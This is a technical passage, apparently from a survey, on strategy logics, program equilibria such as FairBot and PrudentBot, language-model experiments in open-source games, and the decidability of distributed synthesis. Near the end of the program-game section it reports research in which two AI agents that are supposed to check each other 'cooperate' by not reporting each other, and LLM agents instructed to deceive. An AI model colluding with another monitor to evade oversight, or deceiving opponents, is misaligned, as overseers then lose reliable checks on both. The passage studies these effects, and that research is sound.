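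The definition as printed does not quite fit the paper's results. It makes Eloise act the same way at any two positions that differ only in hidden policies, including when she chooses a side of an "or". She would then lose even on "for every policy of player 1, either player 1's coin shows heads under it or it does not", because she would have to pick one half without seeing the policy. The definition also lets her distinguish positions in which an agent follows different policies, so a hidden policy becomes visible as soon as an agent starts to follow it. The results make sense if Eloise is blind to hidden policies only when she chooses a policy, including after agents have started to follow the hidden ones.

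In the black-box semantics, too, a statement and its negation can both be false. For example, "player 2 can match every policy of player 1" is false, and so is its negation, "player 1 has a policy that player 2 can never match".

### Why hidden policies are cheaper to check

The complexity result of Fijalkow and colleagues concerns the Nested-Goals fragment. Formulas in this fragment have a block of policy quantifiers followed by goals joined with "and", "or" and "not". A goal can contain further goals, so an agent may switch during a run to another policy from the same block. A formula can also contain a new block of quantifiers, provided that what follows the new block does not depend on the policies from the earlier one. The fragment can express everything ATL* can, as well as the existence of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

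| Logic and semantics | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Nested Goals, black-box | 3EXPTIME-complete |
| Nested Goals, white-box | non-elementary |

The class 3EXPTIME adds one more exponential to 2EXPTIME. Under the white-box semantics, the number of exponentials grows with the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". Mogavero and colleagues showed that this happens even with only one agent.

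The black-box semantics avoids this growth because the order of its quantifiers does not matter. The formula ∀s ∃t φ is true exactly if ∃t ∀s φ is. If Eloise can win the game for the first formula, she picks the same t for every s, so this t also makes the second formula true. The other direction is immediate. One can therefore move every ∃ in a block to the front, leaving at most one alternation. The two semantics agree on the resulting formula, so the white-box algorithm of Berthon and colleagues applies. It needs at most k + 2 exponentials for k alternations, so at most three here. If a formula contains further blocks, the algorithm evaluates the innermost first, labels the positions where they are true, and treats the labels as ordinary propositions.

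Three exponentials are also necessary, even for formulas with all their "there is" quantifiers in front. (The one-alternation fragment of Chatterjee and colleagues needs only two, but it has just two players, who take turns, and no nested goals.) The black-box semantics doesn't make formulas of this shape, such as the one for Nash equilibrium, any easier to check. It makes formulas with more alternations easier to check because it gives them a simpler meaning. For example, if the question is whether a reviewer 2 whose designer has read x can always match reviewer 1's verdict, a black-box check will quickly return "false", but the correct answer is "true".

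These bounds assume that agents see every position. Fijalkow and colleagues leave open the complexity of the whole logic under the black-box semantics, even when agents have this full information.

### Components built in order and policies nobody discloses

Fijalkow and colleagues give one application for each semantics. In a software project that builds processes one after another, each new process may have access to the earlier ones, which fits the white-box semantics. A person working with a robot may not announce their policy or even know it, so the robot's policy should not depend on it.

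The white-box semantics fits only if the order of the quantifiers matches the order in which the policies are built. If reviewer 1 exists before anyone designs reviewer 2, then ∀x ∃y describes the situation correctly, and the designer can copy the verdict that reviewer 1 would have given. The designer chooses y once, before deployment, rather than having reviewer 2 read reviewer 1's code while running. Because y is designed for one particular x, reviewer 2 no longer matches reviewer 1 if an update changes reviewer 1's verdict, although the formula remains true.

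When the other agent is a person or an outside agent with an undisclosed policy, the black-box semantics requires one policy y that works against every policy x. This worst-case guarantee can be stricter than necessary, since a robot may fail the check because of a policy that no person would follow. The behavioural semantics fits an intermediate case, in which an agent learns what the other is doing at each step soon enough to respond, but cannot look further ahead.

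Many systems contain both kinds of agents, so Fijalkow and colleagues also define a logic with public and private quantifiers. The distinction matters only for "for every" quantifiers, because Eloise always knows the policies she has chosen herself. In the example with two cops, suppose the first cop's policy s₁ and the robber's policy t are given, and the second cop must choose a policy that guarantees a catch. The robber's policy is private. If s₁ is private too, the second cop has no such policy, because it does not know which direction the first cop leaves uncovered. If s₁ is public, the second cop covers that direction and the robber cannot escape. A public quantifier for s₁ thus represents a private channel between the cops.

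In a longer example, a smuggler goes left, goes right or waits in each round, while a cop goes left or right and catches the smuggler if they choose the same direction. The smuggler can wait but must always move again eventually. If the smuggler's policy is public, the cop can work out when and where the smuggler will next move and go the same way. If it is private, the cop needs a single policy that catches every possible smuggler, and none exists because, for any policy the cop picks, some smuggler always goes the opposite way.

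## Programs that read each other's source code

Under the white-box semantics, a designer reads policy x and then chooses y, so only y depends on the other policy. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other program's text as input and outputs an action, so each action can depend on the other program. Such a game may not have a definite outcome. For example, if each program cooperates exactly when the other does, the two rules are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting.

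Most research on program games uses the prisoner's dilemma. These are the payoffs in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from cooperation to defection always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If the players choose actions directly and play only once, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

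### Comparing the two texts

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later papers call this program CliqueBot. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, and two CliqueBots form one. They cooperate, so each player gets 2. If player 1 submits anything else, the comparison fails, player 2's CliqueBot defects, and player 1 gets at most 1. Player 1 can't pass the comparison and then defect, because a program that did so would have a different text from CliqueBot.

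The same idea works in any game. The players all submit the same program, which contains an agreed plan and, for each player, a punishment that the others carry out if that player submits a different program. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain in equilibrium every achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome. An agreement that both players toss a coin to choose their moves, which gives each 1.5 on average, is also an equilibrium.

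CliqueBot is fragile because it responds to the text of a program, not to the policy that the text implements. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or has been translated from Python into C++. If two groups of programmers each write their own version, one group's CliqueBots will never cooperate with the other's.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would predict what its opponent will do. If both programs try to do this by running each other's code, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their *FairBot* cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and it can also express statements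 about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that when two FairBots meet, both of their proof searches succeed, even though each seems to depend on the other. The theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic", then it also proves φ. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □φ → φ only for statements that it can prove anyway, although the formula just expresses that proofs can be trusted.

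Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because this is what the two programs do.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two halves of step 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 3 and 2.
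5. A ∧ B, from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

So a proof that both programs cooperate exists, and both act on it by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. No step compares the two programs' source code, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if the systems have enough in common.

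The argument leads to cooperation only because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The opposite rule, which later papers call CupodBot, is to cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects. With "defects" in place of "cooperates", the same five steps prove that two CupodBots defect against each other, so they do worse than two FairBots even though their rule sounds more trusting.

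FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. *PrudentBot* fixes this by adding a second condition. It cooperates if both Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

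### Computing the outcome of a match

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program Equilibrium* had already approached program games through model checking. Its programs set conditions on each other's actions, and a solution is a combination of actions that satisfies all the conditions. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several solutions or none. For example, "cooperate if the other does" has two solutions against itself and none against "cooperate if the other defects".

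FairBot and PrudentBot avoid this problem because their conditions concern what is provable. They are *modal agents*, which means that a formula of provability logic defines them and that every mention of an opponent's action in this formula stands inside a □. Write [X(Y)] for "X cooperates with Y" and ⊥ for a contradiction, so that ¬□⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The two definitions are then:

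- [FairBot(X)] ↔ □[X(FairBot)]
- [PrudentBot(X)] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DefectBot)])

To compute a match between modal agents, one evaluates these formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, even □⊥. Because the opponent's actions stand inside a □, the values at each level depend only on earlier ones, and there is exactly one way to fill in the table. After finitely many levels the values stop changing, and the final value is what actually happens. Here is PrudentBot against CooperateBot:

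| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | false | true | true | true |
| If it is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

PrudentBot cooperates at a level if the statements in the first and third rows are true at all lower levels. It cooperates at level 0 because there are no lower levels, and at level 1 because both statements are true at level 0. From level 2 on, it defects because the statement in the third row is false at level 1.

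The third row changes when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, because □⊥ is true there, and defects at every later level. The third row is still true at every level, because its condition, "if Peano arithmetic is consistent", is false at level 0. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore cooperate at every level. The second search needs the extra axiom because, without that condition, the exception at level 0 would make PrudentBot defect against FairBot and against itself.

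Calculating every match between four programs gives these payoffs for player 1:

| Player 1 submits | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the table, two DefectBots form an equilibrium, and so does any pair made up of FairBots and PrudentBots. An equilibrium among four programs might disappear if players could submit a fifth. The cooperative ones here would remain, because no program can defect against FairBot or PrudentBot while getting it to cooperate, so no deviation earns more than 2. Barasz and colleagues published a program that computes such matches and used it to check their results.

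### Proofs of limited length

No computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not cover this program, because the proof whose existence it guarantees might be longer than k characters. Critch proves a version that does. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than log k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. The system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

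If p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", the required premise follows from the program's code, with f(k) = k. So FairBot cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome. At first, all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The result also holds for different programs with different limits, provided that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does, and allows longer proofs for longer opponents.

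Limiting proof length makes cooperation by proof computable but not practical, since searching all texts of up to k characters takes time exponential in k. The limit also makes some matches harder to analyse. When FairBot plays CupodBot without limits, the level-by-level method quickly shows that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With limits, the outcome was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it by transposition in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

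Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each of these two programs into the other. If the proof system treats the two words alike, the swap also turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that FairBot defects. If FairBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, it would cooperate, but there would also be a proof that it defects. This is impossible if the system proves only true statements, so FairBot finds no proof, and by the same symmetry neither does CupodBot. FairBot therefore defects by default and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and earns 0.

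Duclaux and colleagues also formalised their framework in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof. Some of their outcomes depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths, and for these the checked theorem assumes an answer to that question.

### Simulation that stops by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids endless simulation with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and copies its action. When two copies of this program play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that action, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, a chain contains ten runs on average.

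This program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so DefectBot's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If ε is less than one half, this is below the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation. An opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε), which is then highest at q = 1, so two copies of the program form an equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, however, the program can occasionally cooperate with an opponent that defects.

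With three players, each program simulates the two others with probability 1 − ε, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it deletes numbers from the start of the sequence and simulates all the programs, itself included, on what remains. The deletions give the simulated programs smaller counts, so the nesting must end.

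In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game and can punish whoever defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers, this approach can achieve every feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The number of simulations can still become very large, but if the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

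If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates can share their loot equally and get 10 gold pieces each. One pirate can instead defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same in all the simulations. The other two then notice nothing a quarter of the time. When they do notice, their punishment doesn't reliably coincide with the actual defection, because their random numbers are independent of the defector's. The defector averages at least 10 21/32 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's comparison of texts can in this setting.

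### What a verifier can decide about arbitrary programs

All these constructions restrict the programs or the search, and without a restriction no general method can predict the outcome of a match. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, an opponent can be written to run any given program M and then cooperate. It cooperates exactly if M eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every M.

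Tennenholtz avoids the problem with a programming language that has no loops. Every program in it stops, so a verifier can run the match. Modal agents can make much richer judgements about each other, but the verifier must already have their formulas, because it cannot take an arbitrary program and work out whether some formula describes it.

Limiting time or proof length allows any program to be an opponent, but leaves some answers inconclusive. FairBot defects if it finds no short proof that its opponent will cooperate. It is therefore never exploited, but it may miss a chance to cooperate with a willing opponent.

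Cooper and colleagues use a similar approximation. Their programs need to determine whether another program's action depends on its private random numbers, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem, so they instead check whether the program reads those numbers. This check can wrongly treat a program as dependent on numbers it reads and then ignores, but it only requires observing the program as it runs.

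### Objections

Tennenholtz's theorem allows so many equilibria that it predicts very little. The proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues narrow the choice only if the players submit programs like FairBot. Two FairBots cannot end up defecting, but two DefectBots are also in equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is also an easy case, because cooperation is the only outcome that such programs could sensibly be designed to reach. When a game has several good outcomes and the players prefer different ones, Barasz and colleagues admit that the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot only turn it into a bargaining problem.

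A second objection is that it seems unfair for PrudentBot to exploit the harmless CooperateBot by defecting against it. Barasz and colleagues reply by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. Nobody thinks the host should return the favour by infecting friends. CooperateBot behaves the same way whatever others do to it, so other programs have no reason to cooperate with it.

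*JustBot* cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with opponents whose source code exactly matches FairBot's. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave identically and modal agents respond only to behaviour. A guarantee against modal agents may therefore fail against ordinary programs. No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

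The most important practical objection is that the disclosed code may not be the code that runs. A player who shows FairBot and runs DefectBot earns 3 against an honest FairBot. Barasz and colleagues themselves call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer receives and executes the programs, so the code they read is the code that runs. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts as another application. In these settings it is reasonable to assume that the disclosed code is the code that runs, but none of the proofs establishes this.

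Even honest disclosure can leave the policy unclear. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which is one reason they prefer simulation. Duclaux and colleagues drop the assumption of full access. In their model, a *transparency map* takes the opponent's program and returns a probability distribution over programs, and a player's program receives only this distribution. The model reduces to the usual program game if the map always identifies the opponent, and to the original game if it returns the same distribution for every opponent.

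In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which successful programs become more common. They do not treat this as good news, because in their application two AI agents are supposed to check each other, and "cooperation" means that neither reports the other.

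### Language models as players

Theorems about program games give little evidence about which programs players would actually write. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored that code and played randomly. Language models can write and interpret programs, which has made new experiments possible.

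Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the original programs and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes on programs that use randomness. This task is much easier than predicting the outcome of a program game, because the opponent is fixed and simple, and running the code for ten rounds gives the answer.

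In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. Before each new stage, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the last one. The programs also received each other's code while running. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where useful. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which loses that player more than the taker gains.

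The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first stage, but the agents kept adapting to it. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the strategic responses after that stage as independent of the opponent's previous program. The agents thus moved from writing programs that read the opponent's code to reading that code themselves and writing new programs in response. This is closer to white-box policy choice than to FairBot, except that the opponent can revise its program at the same time.

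Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution among the three types of agent. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents. They call these results approximate program equilibria, but the term is too strong because an equilibrium has to withstand every alternative program, and the simulation included only three sets of instructions given to one model.

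Glass replaces the code with ordinary prose. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and may base the decision on a document that describes the other player's policy. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the dictator's policy implies. Glass entered nine policies and had each play both roles against every policy, including itself. "Mirror", which shares with a policy if and only if that policy would share with it, scored highest. The two unconditional policies, "always take" and "always share", came last. As dictator, eight of the nine policies kept everything when playing against "always take", and four kept everything when playing against "always share".

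When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as Glass points out. The model chose sharing. Löb's theorem determines the result for two FairBots, but here the result depends on how the judge reads an ambiguous instruction, and another judge could decide differently without making an error. The payoffs also favour policies that share widely. For a sum of 60, receiving one share offsets giving about five, so a policy loses little by sharing too widely but loses a lot if the judge misreads it as selfish.

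## What can be decided when agents remember everything

A concurrent game structure has finitely many positions and actions, but an agent with perfect recall has infinitely many policies, because its next action can depend on a history of any length. A model checker therefore cannot try the policies one by one. Algorithms can still determine what agents can achieve if the agents see everything, but no algorithm can do so in every case if two agents see different things. Maubert and Murano trace this impossibility result to Gary Peterson and John Reif (1979) and to Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner (1990). The problem, called *distributed synthesis*, is to decide whether agents with different observations have policies that jointly guarantee a specification, and to construct these policies if they exist.

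### Two agents that must simulate a computer

Distributed synthesis is undecidable because a specification can force two agents to reproduce a computation of any length. An invented game illustrates this with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. We can write the machine's tape contents, head position and internal state as a single row of symbols, called C₀ at the start and Cₜ after t steps. Each symbol in Cₜ₊₁ depends only on the symbol at the same place in Cₜ and that symbol's two neighbours.

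The agents are two writers and an environment. At a step of its choosing, the environment asks a writer to write down a row, and the writer then writes one symbol per step. Each writer gets at most one request and sees only its own. There are four rules:

1. If a writer's request comes at step 0, it writes C₀.
2. If both requests come at the same step, both writers write the same row.
3. If writer 2's request comes exactly one step after writer 1's, writer 2 writes the row that the machine would produce in one step from writer 1's row.
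4. Nobody ever writes the symbol for a halted machine.

Suppose writer 2's request comes at step 1. If writer 1's came at step 0, writer 1 is writing C₀, and rule 3 requires writer 2 to write C₁. Writer 2 doesn't know when writer 1's request came, so it must write C₁ whenever its own comes at step 1. Rule 2 then forces writer 1 to write C₁ too if its request comes at step 1. The same argument applies to each later step in turn, so each writer must write Cₜ if its request comes at step t.

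If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, a request at step 1,000 forces a writer to break rule 4. If the machine never halts, writing Cₜ always works. The writers therefore have successful policies if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such policies exist could also decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

The rules need only a finite model. Because the writers work at the same speed, the model can check rule 3 by remembering the last three symbols that writer 1 wrote. It can mark every violation with the proposition *error*, and the question is then whether this formula is true:

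⟨⟨writer 1, writer 2⟩⟩ G ¬*error*

This is a formula of plain ATL, so ATL is undecidable as well. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, credit a 2011 proof of this to Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea. According to *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies*, the problem is undecidable even if the agents only have to reach a target position.

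### When one agent sees everything the other sees

If writer 2 can see both requests, the writers no longer have to simulate anything. Writer 1 can write C₀ whenever its request comes. Writer 2 writes C₁ if its request comes one step after writer 1's, and C₀ otherwise. This strategy satisfies all the rules unless the machine halts in its first step, and it is easy to check whether it does.

The writers now have hierarchical information, and distributed synthesis for temporal goals is decidable for all systems with this property. Berthon and colleagues generalised the result to Strategy Logic, where formulas can also alternate between "there is a policy" and "for every policy". Their result applies to *hierarchical instances*, which are pairs of a formula and a model where any quantifier inside the scope of another has observations at least as fine as the outer one's.

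This means that the deployer's quantifier must come first, because the reviewer sees more than the deployer. "There are policies for the deployer and the reviewer that achieve F *right*" satisfies the condition, because swapping neighbouring "there is" quantifiers doesn't change the meaning. "For every policy of the deployer there is one for the reviewer" satisfies it too. "For every policy of the reviewer there is one for the deployer" doesn't, and swapping its quantifiers would change the meaning. A hierarchical system therefore doesn't make every formula about it decidable.

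### Policies as labels on a tree

Maubert and Murano's algorithm for hierarchical instances extends the method of Berthon and colleagues to knowledge. It first unfolds the game into an infinite tree with one node for each history. A policy then labels each node with an action, so a question about policies becomes a question about labels.

To describe such trees, they use an extension of CTL\*, a temporal logic that adds the operator A ("on every branch") to LTL. *Quantified CTL\** also has quantifiers over labels, so that ∃p φ means "one can mark some of the nodes with p in such a way that φ is true". The translation goes as follows:

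1. Replace each position by a list that contains what each observation relation reveals about it, followed by the position itself.
2. For each policy variable x and action c, introduce a label that means "x prescribes c here". Translate "there is a policy x with observation o" as "one can place these labels so that every node has exactly one, and nodes that look the same under o have the same one".
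3. When a formula binds agent a to x, note that a now follows x.
4. Translate "φ holds under the current policies" as "φ holds on every branch on which the agents take the actions on their labels".
5. Leave the knowledge operators as they are.

The models of Maubert and Murano allow only one initial position, so the reviewer and deployer example would need an extra root. The reviewer acts at the two nodes below the root, and the deployer acts at the four nodes below those. A uniform policy of the deployer is a labelling in which good/silent and bad/silent have the same label, and so do good/objected and bad/objected.

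A tree automaton then decides whether suitable labels exist. This is a finite machine that reads an infinite tree from the root down and splits into copies where the tree branches. The copies can't communicate, so they can't ensure that two nodes on different branches get the same label. The algorithm therefore merges the nodes that look the same under o and guesses the labels on the smaller tree, where each merged group has only one label.

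The order of the quantifiers matters because merging discards detail. The algorithm works from the innermost quantifier outwards, and it can keep merging if the observations become coarser as it goes. If an outer quantifier had finer observations than an inner one, the algorithm would have to recover distinctions it had already discarded. This happens with the two original writers in either order, because each sees something the other doesn't.

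Before the automaton can guess labels, the algorithm usually has to convert it into another form, which can make it exponentially larger. Longer formulas can require more of these conversions, so the running time is non-elementary. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because Strategy Logic is already non-elementary with full information, which is a special case of hierarchical information.

### Knowledge that does not depend on the labels

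Under the uninformed semantics, whether the deployer knows that the build is good depends on the tree and on the deployer's observations, but not on the labels. The algorithm can therefore deal with such a formula without knowing which policies it will choose. To make sure that this is always possible, Maubert and Murano require every knowledge formula to be *free*, which means that it must not refer to a policy introduced outside it. Adapted to the deployer, their examples are:

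- ∃y (deployer, y) K_deployer A X *shipped* is not allowed. The operator A covers the branches on which the deployer follows y, and the quantifier for y is outside K.
- ∃y (deployer, y) K_deployer (deployer, ?) A X *shipped* is allowed. The binding (deployer, ?) releases the deployer from y, so A covers everything the deployer might do.
- ∃y (deployer, y) K_deployer ∃z (deployer, z) A X *shipped* is allowed, because the policy z that matters for A comes from a quantifier inside K.

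The informed semantics violates this condition even for facts about the present. Suppose ∃x has introduced the reviewer's policy. To say with the ordinary knowledge operator that an informed deployer knows the build is good, one has to write

K_deployer (*follows-x* → *good*)

where *follows-x* means that the reviewer has so far done what x prescribes. At bad/silent, this is true only if the node above it, bad/new, has the label "x prescribes silence". The formula inside K thus refers to labels that a quantifier outside K has placed. To evaluate it at good/silent, the automaton would have to look up a label on the other branch, and its copies cannot do that.

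Model checking is decidable for hierarchical instances with free knowledge formulas, so distributed synthesis under the uninformed semantics is decidable on hierarchical systems. Puchala sketched a proof of the synthesis result in 2010 for his version of the semantics, which covers every possible continuation of the game. In Maubert and Murano's version, specifications can also express that some continuation has a given property, and can introduce new policies inside K. For instance, a specification can require that the best-informed agent eventually knows that it could switch to a policy under which it would always know p.

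The new policy may also come with different observations. A program may gain access to variables it could not read before, or a robot may lose a sensor. The logic records which observations each agent had and when, so an agent that loses a sensor still remembers what the sensor showed. This record affects only what the agent knows, and a new policy has to be uniform only for the observations that come with it.

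### Equilibria under hierarchical information

Maubert and Murano also apply their result to *rational synthesis*, which asks whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies a given specification. Using R and D for the goals of the reviewer and the deployer as before, and S(x, y) for the specification, the formula is

∃y ∃x [ S(x, y) ∧ ∀x′ (R(x′, y) → R(x, y)) ∧ ∀y′ (D(x, y′) → D(x, y)) ]

This instance is not hierarchical, because the deployer's alternative policy y′ comes after the reviewer's policy x even though the deployer sees less. Maubert and Murano solve this by letting the alternative policies depend on everything that happens in the game, as Berthon and colleagues had done for Nash equilibria.

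Letting a deviating agent see everything does not eliminate any equilibria, because a profile in these models produces only one run. If such an agent can improve its result by deviating, the deviation leads to one particular new run, which the agent could also produce without seeing anything by following a fixed list of actions. Rational synthesis is therefore decidable on hierarchical systems, even when the agents' goals mention knowledge in the uninformed sense.

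The argument fails when a profile has to work from several initial positions, as in the reviewer and deployer example. In one equilibrium of that example, the reviewer never objects and the deployer, whose goal is F *right*, always holds. A deployer that could see the build would ship good builds and hold bad ones, so a check that allowed such deviations would wrongly reject this equilibrium. A modeller can restore a single initial position by adding an agent that chooses the build's quality, but that agent also needs a policy, and the equilibrium then covers only the quality that this policy selects.

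### Secrecy under the informed semantics

This algorithm does not work with informed knowledge, and the problem itself can become undecidable, because a specification can then require an agent not to use some of its information.

In the game where writer 2 sees both requests, add an observer that takes no actions. It sees writer 2's request and everything writer 2 writes, but nothing that concerns writer 1. Also add a fifth rule. If writer 2's request comes at step 1 or later, the observer must never find out whether writer 1's request came at the same step or one step earlier. As a formula, this is

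G (*requested* → (¬K_observer ¬*same* ∧ ¬K_observer ¬*earlier*))

where *requested* is true once writer 2 has had a request at step 1 or later.

Under the uninformed semantics, the new rule has no effect, and the writers can use the same shortcut as before. Whatever writer 2 writes, the observer considers it possible that writer 2 would have written the same thing in either case.

Now suppose the observer knows writer 2's policy. If writer 2 uses the shortcut, the observer can tell from the row (C₀ or C₁) when writer 1's request came. To keep this secret, writer 2 must write the same row in both cases, as if it could not see writer 1's request. The first four rules then force both writers to simulate the machine again, so the problem is undecidable, even though writer 2 still sees everything that writer 1 sees and only one agent knows one other agent's policy.

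In this example, the observer and writer 1 each see something that the other doesn't, so only the two writers form a hierarchy. In 2005, Ron van der Meyden and Thomas Wilke proved the stronger result that distributed synthesis under the informed semantics is undecidable even if all the agents' observations form a hierarchy. Their agents know every policy except the environment's. In the 2021 logic, a model lists whose policies each agent knows. The logic can express this synthesis problem, so *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* concludes that model checking the logic is undecidable under hierarchical information too.

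Decidability also depends on the type of knowledge requirement. Belardinelli and colleagues report that van der Meyden and Wilke also found a decidable case for hierarchical systems, provided that specifications only require agents to know things, not to be ignorant of them. "Ship only builds that you know to be good" meets this condition, but the observer's rule does not. A profile can satisfy a requirement to know something just by avoiding certain runs. To keep something secret, it must also produce a second run that looks the same to the observer but in which the secret is different. The agents therefore have to coordinate their behaviour across runs, as the two writers do.

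### Checking policies that already exist

These undecidability results concern the search for policies. If every agent already has a finite-state program, verification only requires checking a closed system. An ordinary knowledge operator expresses informed knowledge when evaluated on that system and uninformed knowledge when evaluated on the original game structure.

A knowledge claim of this kind compares several runs of one system. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, so it can express such comparisons. "In some run, agent i knows that ψ holds" becomes "there is a run π₁ such that ψ holds on every run π₂ that looks the same as π₁ to agent i". Model checking HyperLTL is decidable, but each alternation between "there is a run" and "for every run" can add another exponential to the complexity. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*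 (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation but itself relies on hierarchical information.

Beutner and Finkbeiner turn the formula into a game in which each quantified run has its own player, who builds that run one step at a time. In a formula that begins "there is a run π₁ such that for every run π₂", the first player must not see π₂. Otherwise it could keep adapting π₁ to π₂ and win even if no single π₁ worked for every π₂. They therefore let each player see only the runs that come earlier in the formula. Later players see at least as much as earlier ones, which puts the game in the decidable class.

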